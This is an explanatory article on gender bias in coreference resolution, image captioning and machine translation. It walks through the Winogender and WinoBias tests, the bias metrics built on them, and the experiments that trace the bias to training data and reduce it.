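# Gender bias in coreference resolution and image captioning, and what it shares with machine translation

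## How three language tasks come to decide a person's gender

Gender bias in language technology is the tendency of programs to get people's gender wrong more often for women than for men, or more often when someone's job or surroundings don't fit a stereotype. Researchers have documented it in three tasks, among others. Coreference resolution means deciding which words in a text refer to the same person or thing, for example which person "she" is. Image captioning means writing a sentence that describes a picture. Machine translation means turning text in one language into text in another. These programs regularly have to decide a person's gender before they can produce an answer, even though nobody builds them for that purpose.

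The people affected by these mistakes often cannot detect them. A blind reader who relies on an automatic description cannot check it against the picture. If a system translates a female doctor's title into the masculine in Spanish, or a male housekeeper's into the feminine in Italian, that person may never see the translation.

### Where each task commits to a gender

*Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) includes a test sentence in which a paramedic performs CPR on a passenger "even though she knew it was too late". "She" has to be the paramedic. If the ending is changed to "even though she was already dead", "she" is the passenger. Readers work this out from the events, and would pick the same person if the pronoun were "he". Many coreference programs score how well each person mentioned earlier fits the pronoun, then link the pronoun to the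 person with the highest score. If the paramedic's score drops when the pronoun is "she", the program may link it to the passenger instead. The program assigns gender indirectly, by linking a gendered pronoun to a person, so a program that links "he" to the paramedic but not "she" has in effect treated the paramedic as a man.

A captioning program writes the gendered word itself. *Women also Snowboard* (Burns, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) starts from a program with a common design, in which one network turns the picture into numbers and another writes the caption one word at a time, based on the picture and the words so far. When the caption reaches the person, the program assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. If these are perhaps 0.5 for "woman", 0.3 for "person" and 0.2 for "man", it will usually write "woman". The probabilities depend on the whole picture, so a snowboard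 or a kitchen can change them, just as a face can. Something other than the person that a model uses to guess gender is called a contextual cue.

A captioning system can also avoid deciding a person's gender by writing "person", and some companies have made this their policy. Hanley, Barocas and colleagues (2021), in *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values*, report that Facebook kept gender words out of its automatic descriptions for blind users, and that in 2020 Google's image-labeling service replaced "man" and "woman" with labels such as "person". But in earlier studies that Hanley and colleagues review, blind and low-vision people wanted to know the gender of people in photographs on social networks, although some thought concrete visual details were more appropriate than identity categories.

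Avoiding a choice of gender is rarely as easy in translation. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) uses the sentence "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation." The English nouns don't specify gender, but Spanish requires "el doctor" or "la doctora" and "el enfermero" or "la enfermera", and German requires "Arzt" or "Ärztin" and "Krankenpfleger" or "Krankenschwester". The correct Spanish for the doctor is "la doctora", but to know this a translator must work out that "her" refers to the doctor, which is coreference resolution. The sentence doesn't indicate the nurse's gender, yet Spanish still needs a gendered noun, which forces the program to "make a choice", in the words of *ConGA* (2026), a set of guidelines for marking gender in translation data.

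The same pressure arises when the source language doesn't distinguish "he" from "she". The Finnish pronoun "hän" covers both, as do its counterparts in Turkish and Basque. A program translating from these languages into English has to add a gender or use "they".

### Two errors that often give the same answer

A stereotype error is a wrong answer that follows the usual gender of an occupation or setting. A male default is the choice of "man" or "he" when evidence is weak, whatever the occupation or setting suggests. The two are easy to confuse because they produce the same output for the many occupations stereotyped as male. Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018), in *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, gave Google Translate sentences of the form "hän is an engineer" in a dozen languages. If the translation is "He is an engineer", the program may have followed the stereotype of engineers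 or defaulted to "he", and we can't tell which from that sentence alone.

A program that follows the stereotype and one with a male default both use "he" for an engineer, but for a nurse the first writes "She is a nurse" and the second writes "He is a nurse".

Nurses are a clear example but not a typical one. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez, 2026) tested 15 systems on translation from Basque, and nurse was the only occupation that several of them consistently made feminine. The systems made housekeepers masculine far more often than would be expected in the Basque Country, where 96.5 percent of housekeepers are women. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) found something similar in pictures. Four models that had to guess the gender of faceless hairdressers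 guessed male for 88 to 97 percent of them, although 92 percent of American hairdressers are women. One program can evidently follow the stereotype for some jobs and default to male for others.

Whether a male default is a mistake depends on the source. A masculine noun is plainly wrong if the source contains "she". If the source doesn't indicate gender, "he is a nurse" may be true, and the fault shows only in the pattern across many sentences. Spanish and French complicate this because the masculine is also the conventional form for a person of unspecified gender. Murillo and colleagues attribute the masculine preference partly to that convention and partly to the greater frequency of masculine forms in training data.

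Stereotypes also cause errors about men in jobs held mostly by women. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) shows that in September 2025 ChatGPT translated "housekeeper" as the feminine "la governante", even though the English sentence called the housekeeper "he". A male default could not explain this error. In another example, a farmer called "she" became the masculine "il contadino", which could result from either a stereotype or a male default. Defaults are not always male. In *When the Top Answer Decides* (2026), two models attributed writing with no gender cue to a girl.

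### What the tests measure

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of answers that are right. To look for stereotypes, researchers sort test items into pro-stereotypical ones, where the correct answer matches the occupation's majority gender, and anti-stereotypical ones, where it goes against it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, took the majorities from US labor statistics, in which 90 percent of nurses and 2 percent of carpenters were women. This split is crude because it makes "she" anti-stereotypical for a salesperson, although 48 percent of salespeople were women. Marin-Llobet and colleagues instead treat a job as stereotyped only if fewer than 30 or more than 70 percent of its workers are women.

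The score on pro-stereotypical items minus the score on anti-stereotypical items is the stereotype gap, and zero means the stereotype made no difference. The score for men minus the score for women is the gender gap. A made-up example shows why both are necessary. Suppose a translation test has 200 sentences, each with a pronoun that settles the gender. Fifty concern men in mostly male jobs, fifty women in mostly female jobs, fifty women in mostly male jobs and fifty men in mostly female jobs. Three imaginary programs would score as follows, in percent correct:

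| Program | All | Men | Women | Pro-stereotypical | Anti-stereotypical | Gender gap | Stereotype gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always masculine | 50 | 100 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| Always the job's majority gender | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Always follows the pronoun | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The always-masculine program and the one that goes by the job have the same accuracy for different reasons. Someone who looked only at the stereotype gap would miss the bias in the first program, which calls every woman a man. In *Stereotype and Skew*, De Vassimon Manela, Errington and colleagues (2021) likewise argued that a language model that gave every profession a male pronoun would not be stereotyping but would still be heavily biased.

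Some real systems come close to the always-masculine program. *Gender Inflected or Bias Inflicted* (2023) tested Hindi-to-English translation and found that two systems had accuracy near 50 percent and a large gender gap, while every system had a very small stereotype gap. According to the paper, the stereotype gap may be small because the systems nearly always chose the masculine, or because the stereotype labels came from an English-language list and may fit Hindi-speaking society badly. Poorly fitting labels would shrink the gap whatever the systems did. A gap can also be negative, when a program does better on women or on anti-stereotypical items, and a large negative gap is no more desirable than a large positive one.

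Many papers report F1 where one might expect accuracy. F1 combines two shares, precision and recall. For women in a translation test, precision is the share of the program's feminine nouns that should have been feminine, and recall is the share of the women who received a feminine noun. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which comes out low if either share is low. The always-masculine program has perfect recall for men, but only half its masculine nouns are right, so its F1 for men is about 67 percent and its F1 for women is zero. In coreference resolution the same formula applies to links between phrases: precision is the share of the program's links that are correct, and recall the share of the true links that it found.

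None of these scores completely isolates the male default, because each sentence contains a pronoun that the program may or may not have used. Manna and colleagues therefore replaced "he" and "she" with "they" in their English sentences and counted how many of the Italian job nouns came out masculine. Such a test has no right or wrong answers, so somebody has to decide what share of masculine nouns would be fair. Half is one possibility. Prates and colleagues chose a more lenient standard, under which a translator is biased if it uses "he" for an occupation more often than its proportion of men would warrant.

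### How one score hides the smaller group

An overall score is an average weighted by how many people of each kind the test contains. Burns and colleagues tested their captioning programs on photographs that showed roughly three men for every woman. Their baseline program used the wrong gender word in 12.8 percent of cases overall, but the rate was 4.2 percent for men and 34.1 percent for women. The larger number of men pulled the average down. On a second set with equal numbers of men and women, the same program's error rate rose to 19.3 percent, mostly because women made up a larger share of the set.

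Group size also matters in training, because when a program learns by reducing its total error, getting a small group right lowers that total only slightly.

Burns and colleagues do not count "person" in a caption as an error, so a program that never wrote a gendered word would have an error rate of zero. They therefore also report, separately for men and women, how many captions give the right gender, the wrong gender, or no gender.

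### Whose judgment the labels record

All these measures compare a program's answer with a recorded gender, but the record usually covers less than that term suggests. Burns and colleagues took their gender labels from MSCOCO, a public collection of photographs with five captions each, written by paid annotators. A picture counted as "woman" if at least one caption contained that word and none contained "man", and as "man" if the reverse was true. Nobody asked the people in the photographs their gender. Annotators also named a gender when the picture did not show one, for instance by writing "man" for a snowboarder whose body gave no clue. An error in a captioning test is therefore a disagreement between the program and onlookers about a person's outward appearance.

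The sentences in the coreference and translation tests are invented and don't describe real people, so the tests use pronouns as a proxy for gender. *WinoPron* (2024) objects that this conflates a property of words with a social fact about people. Most of the datasets also recognize only two gender categories. Rudinger and colleagues include sentences with "they" as a third pronoun, and Stanovsky and colleagues reused those sentences, which make up 240 of the 3,888 in their translation test. Manna and colleagues call the restriction to masculine and feminine a major limitation of their own work. Most of this research cannot show how well these programs describe nonbinary people.

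### The hypothesis

In all three tasks, a model with weak evidence about a person's gender may fall back on what was common in its training data, the texts or pictures from which it learned. According to *Gender Coreference and Bias Evaluation at WMT 2020* (2020), the first coreference studies concluded that systems relied more on correlations between pronouns and professions than on the sentence itself. Burns and colleagues suspected that captioning models relied in a similar way on correlations between gender and things in the picture, such as kitchens and snowboards.

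"Weak" here means weak for the program. Any reader who knows what CPR is can understand the sentence about the paramedic, but it may offer almost no usable evidence to a program without that knowledge.

A program that falls back on what was common in its data may make either of two errors, depending on which count it relies on. If it relies on the overall count and the data contain more men than women, it produces a male default. If it relies on the count for a particular job or setting, it produces a stereotype error, because the data may contain more women than men in kitchens, or more "she" than "he" near the word "nurse". Either way, the output could be more lopsided than the data, since a program usually gives only its most likely answer.

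If the hypothesis is right, programs should make fewer mistakes as the evidence about the person gets clearer, and their mistakes should shift when the balance of the training data changes. If a program kept choosing "man" in settings where its training data showed mostly women, that would be evidence against the job-by-job version. The hypothesis could still hold only if the overall count of men and women outweighed the count for that setting.

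## The Winogender test: three coreference systems and sixty occupations

The paramedic sentence belongs to Winogender, a set of 720 sentences that Rudinger and colleagues published in June 2018 to test whether a coreference system changes its answer when only the gender of one pronoun changes. The name comes from Winograd schemas, an older kind of test sentence in which a pronoun could refer to either of two things and the reader has to use the meaning to work out which. A similar test, WinoBias, appeared at the same conference.

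### Building and checking the sentences

Rudinger and colleagues used 60 occupations with one-word names for which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the percentage of women. For each occupation, they wrote two sentences that mention the worker and one other person. The pronoun refers to the worker in the first sentence and to the other person in the second. The two paramedic sentences differ only in their endings. In "she knew it was too late", "she" is the paramedic, and in "she was already dead", "she" is the passenger.

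Each sentence is written with a female pronoun, a male pronoun and "they". Each also has a version that replaces the other person with "someone". For example, the paramedic performs CPR on "someone" instead of "the passenger", which removes any gender association of the word "passenger". With sixty occupations, two sentences per occupation, two versions of the other person and three pronouns, there are 720 sentences, or 240 for each pronoun.

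Swapping "he" for "she" does not change who died, so a system that resolves the sentences correctly will give the same answer to both versions. Any difference between its answers must come from the pronoun's gender. The worker is the right answer in exactly half the sentences, so a perfect system would link 50 percent of male pronouns and 50 percent of female pronouns to the worker.

This reasoning fails if the sentences are unclear to people, or if people also change their answers with the pronoun. Rudinger and colleagues therefore put all 720 sentences to workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and collected ten answers for each. The workers gave the intended answer 94.9 percent of the time. The same workers did so only 86.5 percent of the time on a set of Winograd schemas, so the Winogender sentences are fairly easy. The majority answer was the intended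 one for all but two of the sentences, both of which used "they". *WinoPron* later found typing errors and other inconsistencies in the sentences.

### A table of nouns and their genders

English nouns like "manager" have no grammatical gender, so a program that matches them to "he" or "she" needs information from elsewhere. Many coreference systems took it from a table by Bergsma and Lin in *Bootstrapping Path-Based Pronoun Resolution* (2006). They collected 85 gigabytes of news articles published online over one year and ran them through a parser, a program that identifies the grammatical links between the words of a sentence.

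Their method depends on the chain of links between a noun and a pronoun, which they call a path. In "Dick lost his job", the path is "noun lost pronoun's job", and the two ends nearly always refer to the same person. In "John thanked him for his assistance" the path from "John" to "his" usually connects two different people. To sort useful paths from misleading ones without human labels, Bergsma and Lin first looked at sentences that had a pronoun at both ends. Two pronouns from the same group, such as "I" and "my", probably refer to the same person, and "I" and "his" do not. They scored each path *p* as

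C(p) = N_S / (N_S + N_D),

where N_S is the number of times the two pronouns came from the same group and N_D the number of times they came from different groups. Paths with a high score then served to count gender. Every time a noun stood at one end of such a path and "she" or "her" at the other, the noun received one feminine count. Its probability of being feminine is the feminine share of all its counts.

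The table covers more than 3 million nouns. It lists "president" as 94.1 percent masculine and 3.0 percent feminine, with the rest neuter or plural. It also contains some noise, such as listing "wife" as 9.9 percent masculine.

The table records how a year of web news referred to people, not who holds each job. Rudinger and colleagues compared its percentages with employment statistics for their 60 occupations. The two are correlated at 0.67, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship, but for most occupations the table's percentage is well below the real share of women. For example, only 9.2 percent of mentions of "doctor" in the table are female.

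### How gender enters each system

Rudinger and colleagues tested three systems that anyone could download, each representing a different period in the field.

The oldest design is Stanford's rule-based system, which Lee, Peirsman and colleagues (2011) describe in *Stanford's Multi-Pass Sieve Coreference Resolution System at the CoNLL-2011 Shared Task*. It applies handwritten rules in order, from most to least reliable, and leaves most pronouns to the end. *Deterministic Coreference Resolution Based on Entity-Centric, Precision-Ranked Rules* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2013) gives a fuller account and explains the pronoun rule. The system looks up each noun's gender in the Bergsma and Lin table and one other word list, and links a pronoun to a noun only if their genders agree. A noun of unknown gender may match any pronoun. The system checks candidates in a fixed order that favors grammatical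 subjects and stops at the first match. The settings on the Stanford NLP Group's web page for the software, *Stanford Deterministic Coreference Resolution System*, include separate lists of male, female and neutral words, so the original table's percentages have been converted to categories before the rule applies.

Suppose "paramedic" is on the male list and "passenger" has no listed gender. Given "he", the system checks the paramedic first, finds no conflict and stops there, however the sentence ends. Given "she", it rejects the paramedic for the wrong gender and moves on to the passenger. It would be right about "he knew it was too late" and "she was already dead" but wrong about the other two versions, because the rule doesn't consider what CPR is or who might have died.

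*Easy Victories and Uphill Battles in Coreference Resolution* (Durrett and Klein, 2013) presents the statistical system. The system describes every possible link by many simple features, gives each feature a weight learned from documents that people had labeled, and chooses the link with the highest total weight. Some features combine the candidate noun with the pronoun, such as "the noun is *nurse* and the pronoun is *she*". Others combine the pronoun with the noun's gender in the Bergsma and Lin table. Gender can raise or lower a link's total, but gender alone does not rule a link out, because other evidence may outweigh it.

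Rudinger and colleagues suspected that features pairing a job with a pronoun do the most harm for rare occupations, where a system may draw a confident conclusion from a handful of examples. This may be less of a problem than they suggest in Durrett and Klein's system, which replaces any word that occurs fewer than 20 times in the training data with its part of speech. For a rare occupation, the table seems the more likely source of bias.

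Clark and Manning built the neural system, which they describe in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Mention-Ranking Coreference Models* (2016). It turns the words in and around each candidate into vectors, lists of numbers learned from the contexts where a word occurs. A network with three hidden layers converts these into a score for each candidate, and the system again picks the highest. Rudinger and colleagues write that the systems they tested all draw on the Bergsma and Lin table. However, the list of inputs in Clark and Manning's *Improving Coreference Resolution by Learning Entity-Level Distributed Representations* (2016) includes word vectors, distances, speakers and matching strings, but not gender. If that list is complete, the neural system must have picked up its gender associations from the labeled training documents and from the word vectors, which were first learned from a large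 collection of news text.

### What happened when the pronoun changed

All three systems gave different answers to sentences that differed only in "he" and "she". In percent, the results were:

| System | Male-female pairs answered differently | Male pronouns linked to the worker | Female pronouns linked to the worker | "They" linked to the worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 68 | 72 | 29 | 1 |
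| Statistical | 28 | 71 | 63 | 50 |
| Neural | 13 | 87 | 80 | 36 |

All three systems linked male pronouns to the worker more often than female pronouns. The difference was 43 percentage points in the rule-based system and 7 or 8 points in the other two. The low figures for "they" probably have another cause. Rudinger and colleagues point out that "they" can be singular or plural, and the systems often linked it to neither person.

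The statistical system changed its answer in 28 percent of the pairs, about 67 of 240, but the worker's share of links fell by only 8 points, or about 19 sentences, when "he" became "she". In many of the other changed pairs, the worker must have gained a link when the pronoun became female, or the system must have switched between the other person and no link. A pure male default would only take links away from the worker when the pronoun became female. One would expect changes in both directions from a system that follows stereotypes and prefers "she" for some jobs.

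The fall from 68 to 13 percent does not show that the neural system resolved pronouns much more accurately. It linked 87 percent of male pronouns to the worker when the correct share was 50, so it wrongly chose the worker in at least 88 of the 120 sentences where "he" was the other person. A system that nearly always picks the worker has few opportunities to change its answer when the pronoun's gender changes, and that alone will make its answers look fairly even-handed.

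### Matching the bias to the jobs

Rudinger and colleagues tested whether the errors followed the usual gender of each job by giving every occupation a score. The score was the percentage of female pronouns that a system linked to the occupation minus the percentage of male pronouns. A score of 100 means the system linked every "she" to that worker and no "he", and −100 means the reverse. They compared the scores with two estimates of the share of women in each occupation, one from the Bergsma and Lin table and one from employment statistics.

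| System | Correlation with the text table | Correlation with employment |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| Statistical | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Neural | 0.35 | 0.31 |

Every system's preferences matched the gender balance in news text more closely than the balance in actual employment. The match was closest in the rule-based system, whose use of the table is also the easiest to trace. The table accounts for about three quarters of the variation in the rule-based system's preferences and about an eighth in the neural system's, based on the squared correlations.

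The two weaker sets of correlations call for some caution. Each occupation appears with only four male and four female pronouns, so its score can move only in steps of 25 points. The neural system changed its answer in about 31 pairs, so at least about half of the 60 occupations must have scored exactly zero. Scores this coarse would weaken the correlation even if the system's underlying preferences followed the table closely.

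### The "gotcha" sentences

Accuracy provides a more direct check. Rudinger and colleagues call a sentence a "gotcha" if going by the usual gender of the job leads to the wrong person. In their example, a librarian helps a child choose a book "because he liked to encourage reading". "He" is the librarian, but most librarians are women, so going by the stereotype would rule the librarian out. Rudinger's *Winogender Schemas* (2018), the documentation for the sentences, includes the opposite case, where a nurse notifies a patient that "her blood would be drawn in an hour". Going by the stereotype would wrongly link "her" to the nurse instead of the patient.

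Accuracy in percent was as follows. Each figure covers 120 sentences.

| System | Sentence | Female pronouns | Male pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Ordinary | 38.3 | 51.7 |
| Rule-based | Gotcha | 10.0 | 37.5 |
| Statistical | Ordinary | 50.8 | 61.7 |
| Statistical | Gotcha | 45.8 | 40.0 |
| Neural | Ordinary | 50.8 | 49.2 |
| Neural | Gotcha | 36.7 | 46.7 |

All the systems did worse on gotchas, with both male and female pronouns. Averaged over the two, accuracy fell by 21 points for the rule-based system, 13 for the statistical one and 8 for the neural one. The lowest score was 12 correct out of 120, by the rule-based system on gotchas with female pronouns.

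The systems were less accurate on male pronouns than on female ones in two cases. For the neural system on ordinary sentences, the difference was two sentences out of 120, too small to mean much. The statistical system resolved 40.0 percent of male pronouns correctly in gotchas, compared with 45.8 percent of female ones. Its accuracy fell by almost 22 points for male pronouns between ordinary sentences and gotchas, but by only 5 points for female ones. This is a stereotype error that mainly affects men, but the table does not show which kind. The system may have failed to link "he" to librarians and nurses, or it may have linked "he" to workers in mostly male jobs when the pronoun referred to the other person.

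In this test, the share of pronouns linked to the worker is a better measure of a male default than overall accuracy for men and women. A program that linked every "he" to the worker and every "she" to the other person would get half of each right, so its accuracy would be the same for both genders. All three systems linked male pronouns to the worker more often than female ones.

Almost all these accuracies are also low in absolute terms. Random guessing between the two people would be right 50 percent of the time, and the human answers were right almost 95 percent of the time. The endings that show a reader who the pronoun refers to evidently had little influence on the programs, which fits the idea that the programs rely on gender associations when they can make little use of the sentence itself.

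### From 38.5 percent to none

Rudinger and colleagues use the example of managers to show how a skew can grow from one stage to the next. In US employment statistics, 38.5 percent of managers were women. In the Bergsma and Lin table, only 5.18 percent of mentions of "manager" are female, and none of the three coreference systems linked a female pronoun to "manager".

The drop from 38.5 to 5.18 percent arose before any coreference system was involved. It reflects which managers the news wrote about, plus any errors from the counting method. Part of the drop may come from a difference in definition. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *39 percent of managers in 2015 were women* (2016) counts only people whose main responsibility is planning and directing, and it classifies supervisors who do the same work as their staff under the staff's occupation. Journalists use "manager" more loosely. Bergsma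 and Lin also ran their procedure in two rounds, using the genders from the first to help choose the paths for the second, so an early skew could carry over into the final table.

A simpler explanation for the drop from 5.18 percent to zero is that a coreference system must either link a pronoun to the manager or not. If the evidence favors a male manager even slightly, and nothing else in the sentence outweighs it, the system will give the same answer every time, so a difference of degree in the data becomes all-or-nothing in the output.

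This second drop could occur even with an accurate table. A program that assigned each noun its more frequent gender would class managers as male whether the table listed them as 38.5 percent women or 5.18 percent. Correcting the table would help only if the program also treated mixed occupations as uncertain. The rule-based system already has a way to do this, since it lets a noun of unknown gender match either pronoun.

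The three numbers measure different things, so the example is better as an illustration than as an estimate of how much bias each stage adds. One is a share of workers, another is a share of mentions in the news, and the zero comes from invented sentences with only four female pronouns for each system to resolve. Still, the mechanism is plausible for any chain of programs in which each uses the previous one's output without checking it. Lee and colleagues list summarization and question answering among the uses of coreference resolution. A summarizer that relied on one of these systems could attribute a female manager's decision to someone else, and nothing in its input would show that the link was doubtful.

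### What a clean result would mean

Rudinger and colleagues describe their test as having high positive predictive value and low negative predictive value, meaning that a system has a gender bias if its answers change with the pronoun, but may still have one if they don't. The sentences cover only stereotypes about 60 occupations, and a program could pass by ignoring pronouns. For example, a program that always chose the worker would give the same answers for "he" and "she" but get half the sentences wrong.

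They also consider matching human judgment a minimum standard for a fair system, not the goal, because people bring their own gender biases to such sentences. The paper's opening riddle about a surgeon illustrates this.

A result that shows no bias has become harder to interpret since 2018 because the sentences are public. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey, warns that large language models may have memorized them from their training data. Researchers still use them. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) used Winogender to test how well language models' confidence in an answer matched their chance of being right. GPT-J-6B had the smallest mismatch overall, but its mismatch was substantially larger for female pronouns than for male ones.

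## The WinoBias test: tracing the bias to training data and removing it

Rudinger and colleagues found that coreference systems' preferences followed the gender balance of news text, but this correlation does not show that the text caused the preferences. In 2018, Zhao and colleagues tested for a cause more directly by changing the training data of two coreference systems, retraining them and checking whether the bias shrank. They measured the bias with their own test, WinoBias, whose sentences other researchers have since reused to test translation systems and large language models.

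### Two occupations in every sentence

WinoBias has 3,160 sentences, split evenly between development and test sets. Each sentence mentions two people by occupation and contains one pronoun. Women are a minority in 20 of the 40 occupations used, from carpenters to salespeople, and a majority in the other 20, from editors to secretaries. In six of the 40, women make up between 40 and 60 percent of workers. Zhao and colleagues later replaced "sewer" with "tailor" because "sewer" was ambiguous.

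WinoBias has two types of sentence. Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023), in *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, quote a Type 1 example: "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients." The other version replaces "he" with "she". Grammatically, the pronoun could refer to either person, but readers pick the physician because they know that people with too many clients hire help. Since 38 percent of physicians were women, the "he" version is pro-stereotypical and the "she" version anti-stereotypical.

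In Type 2 sentences, grammar alone determines whom the pronoun refers to. De Vassimon Manela and colleagues quote the pair "The receptionist called the doctor and told him about a new patient" and "The receptionist called the doctor and told her about a new patient." The pronoun must refer to the doctor, because English would require "himself" or "herself" if it referred to the receptionist. In other sentences, the pronoun refers to the job held mostly by women, as in "The doctor called the receptionist and told her to cancel the appointment." There "her" is pro-stereotypical and "him" is anti-stereotypical.

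A system passes if it is equally accurate on pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences of both types.

### How the average gap of 21.1 arises

Zhao and colleagues tested Stanford's rule-based system, Durrett and Klein's statistical system (which they call feature-rich) and a neural system from the University of Washington, the best published at the time. This is a different neural system from the one in the Winogender test. The F1 scores on the development half were as follows, in percent:

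| System | Type | Pro-stereotypical | Anti-stereotypical | Stereotype gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | 1 | 76.0 | 49.4 | 26.6 |
| Neural | 2 | 88.7 | 75.2 | 13.5 |
| Feature-based | 1 | 66.7 | 56.0 | 10.7 |
| Feature-based | 2 | 73.0 | 57.4 | 15.6 |
| Rule-based | 1 | 76.7 | 37.5 | 39.2 |
| Rule-based | 2 | 50.5 | 29.2 | 21.3 |

The gaps here are differences between rounded scores, so a few differ slightly from the published ones. The six gaps total 126.9 points, for an average of 21.1, the figure Zhao and colleagues report in their abstract. The average is 25.5 points for Type 1 and 16.8 for Type 2. The overall average on the test half is about 18.

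If programs rely on gender associations when they have little other evidence, the gap should be smaller in Type 2, where grammar provides clear evidence. The neural system's gap was about half as large in Type 2, as expected, but the feature-based system's gap grew. That system scored 6.3 points higher on Type 2 than on Type 1 for pro-stereotypical sentences, but only 1.4 points higher for anti-stereotypical ones. Grammar seems to have helped it mainly when the stereotype pointed to the same person.

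The rule-based system did worse on Type 2 overall, although those sentences are supposed to be easier. A likely reason is that it checks grammatical subjects first, while the right answer in Type 2 is never the subject.

### Men, women and job titles in OntoNotes

The neural and feature-based systems were both trained on OntoNotes 5.0, a collection of documents in which people marked the phrases that refer to the same thing. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, report that the English training portion contains 2,408 documents and 1.3 million words.

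Zhao and colleagues looked in OntoNotes for entities referred to with a gendered pronoun such as "he" or "she". They left out phrases like "his mother", where "his" refers to someone other than the mother. More than 80 percent of the remaining entities were male. Male mentions were also more than twice as likely as female ones to contain a job title from a list of more than 900. Both patterns held across genres. If the two figures can be combined, OntoNotes contains at least eight mentions of a man with a job title for every such mention of a woman.

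These figures would explain a general bias toward "he" better than they explain stereotyping, since they would not lead a system to choose "she" for a secretary. Zhao and colleagues do not report counts for individual jobs, so their evidence that the data contribute to the stereotype gap comes from retraining.

### Four changes to the data

They first used a program to find the names in OntoNotes and replace them with codes. Each name kept the same code throughout a document, so "Barack Obama" became "E1 E2" and a later "Obama" became "E2". This prepared the text for gender swapping. Changing "his" to "her" in "John went to his house" makes the pronoun clash with the name, but "E1 went to her house" avoids this.

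Gender swapping means adding copies of the training texts with male and female words exchanged. To find which words to exchange, Zhao and colleagues showed phrases from the OntoNotes development set to five workers on Mechanical Turk. The workers marked each phrase as male, female or neither, and rewrote the gendered ones for the other gender. Comparing the original and rewritten phrases gave rules such as "she" to "he", "Mr." to "Mrs." and "mother" to "father". "Her" can become "him" or "his", so its rule depends on its part of speech.

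They then trained each system on the original and swapped documents together. If the originals link "manager" to "he" nine times and to "she" once, the swapped copies link it to "she" nine times and to "he" once, so the combined data has ten of each. Word order, the distance between phrases and what managers do in the text stay the same, so a system can still learn from them.

The other two changes were to resources from outside OntoNotes. The neural system started from GloVe word vectors, and in such vectors "man" tends to be closer to "programmer" than "woman" is. Zhao and colleagues replaced them with debiased vectors, produced by an existing method that removes the gender component from words that should be gender-neutral. The feature-based system used the Bergsma and Lin table instead, so they made the table's male and female counts equal for every noun phrase.

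The researchers did not modify the rule-based system because it cannot be retrained. It also relies on a gender table, so balancing the table's counts might have helped, but they do not report trying this.

### What each change contributed

These are the development results, in percent. "Names" means that codes replaced the names.

| System and changes | Type 1 pro-stereotypical | Type 1 anti-stereotypical | Type 1 gap | Type 2 gap | F1 on OntoNotes |
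|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural, unchanged | 76.0 | 49.4 | 26.6 | 13.5 | 67.7 |
| Names | 73.5 | 51.2 | 22.3 | 16.0 | 66.4 |
| Names, debiased vectors | 67.2 | 59.3 | 7.9 | −0.9 | 66.5 |
| Names, swapping | 65.1 | 59.2 | 5.9 | 2.8 | 66.2 |
| Names, vectors, swapping | 63.9 | 62.8 | 1.1 | −2.1 | 66.3 |
| Feature-based, unchanged | 66.7 | 56.0 | 10.7 | 15.6 | 61.7 |
| Names | 65.9 | 56.8 | 9.1 | 13.5 | 61.3 |
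| Names, balanced counts | 61.8 | 62.0 | −0.2 | 3.6 | 61.2 |
| Names, swapping | 65.0 | 57.3 | 7.7 | 9.6 | 61.0 |
| Names, counts, swapping | 62.3 | 60.4 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 61.0 |

Replacing names did little by itself, and the neural system's Type 2 gap widened. With names replaced, debiased word vectors cut the neural system's Type 1 gap by 14.4 points, and gender swapping cut it by 16.4. Using both cut it by 21.2 points, much less than the sum, so they must remove some of the same bias.

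In the feature-based system, balancing the noun counts alone nearly closed the Type 1 gap, while swapping reduced it by only 1.4 points. Most of this system's bias on Type 1 sentences therefore seems to have come from the Bergsma and Lin table, and much less from OntoNotes. The training data here includes both the labeled documents and the far larger bodies of text from which other people had already built the vectors and the table, so correcting only the labeled documents would leave the second source of bias in place.

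Debiasing barely changed the neural system's average score on Type 1 sentences, which went from 62.7 to 63.4. Its pro-stereotypical score fell from 76.0 to 63.9, while its anti-stereotypical score rose from 49.4 to 62.8. Relying on the stereotype had produced correct answers in one half of the test and wrong answers in the other. After debiasing, the system made about as many mistakes as before, but they no longer fell mainly on people in jobs where their gender is the minority. The feature-based system did improve on Type 2 sentences, where its average rose from 65.2 to 69.9.

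Zhao and colleagues conclude that both systems now pass. This slightly overstates the feature-based system's result, because its remaining Type 1 gap of 1.9 points was statistically significant on the development half. On the test half, all the remaining gaps were between 0.4 and 2.1 points, and none was significant.

Debiasing lowered F1 on ordinary OntoNotes documents only slightly, by 1.4 points for the neural system and 0.7 for the feature-based one. Nearly all of the neural system's drop came from replacing names.

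### Repeating the experiment

Lu and colleagues independently developed gender swapping at about the same time and tried it on the same neural system. They used short sentences that mention only one person, such as "The doctor ran because he is late", and measured how much the score for linking the job to the pronoun changed when "he" became "she". Swapping reduced the average size of this change across occupations by 66 percent, debiased vectors reduced it by 32 percent, and the two together reduced it by 83 percent. F1 on the ordinary test documents stayed within 0.2 points of its original 67.2.

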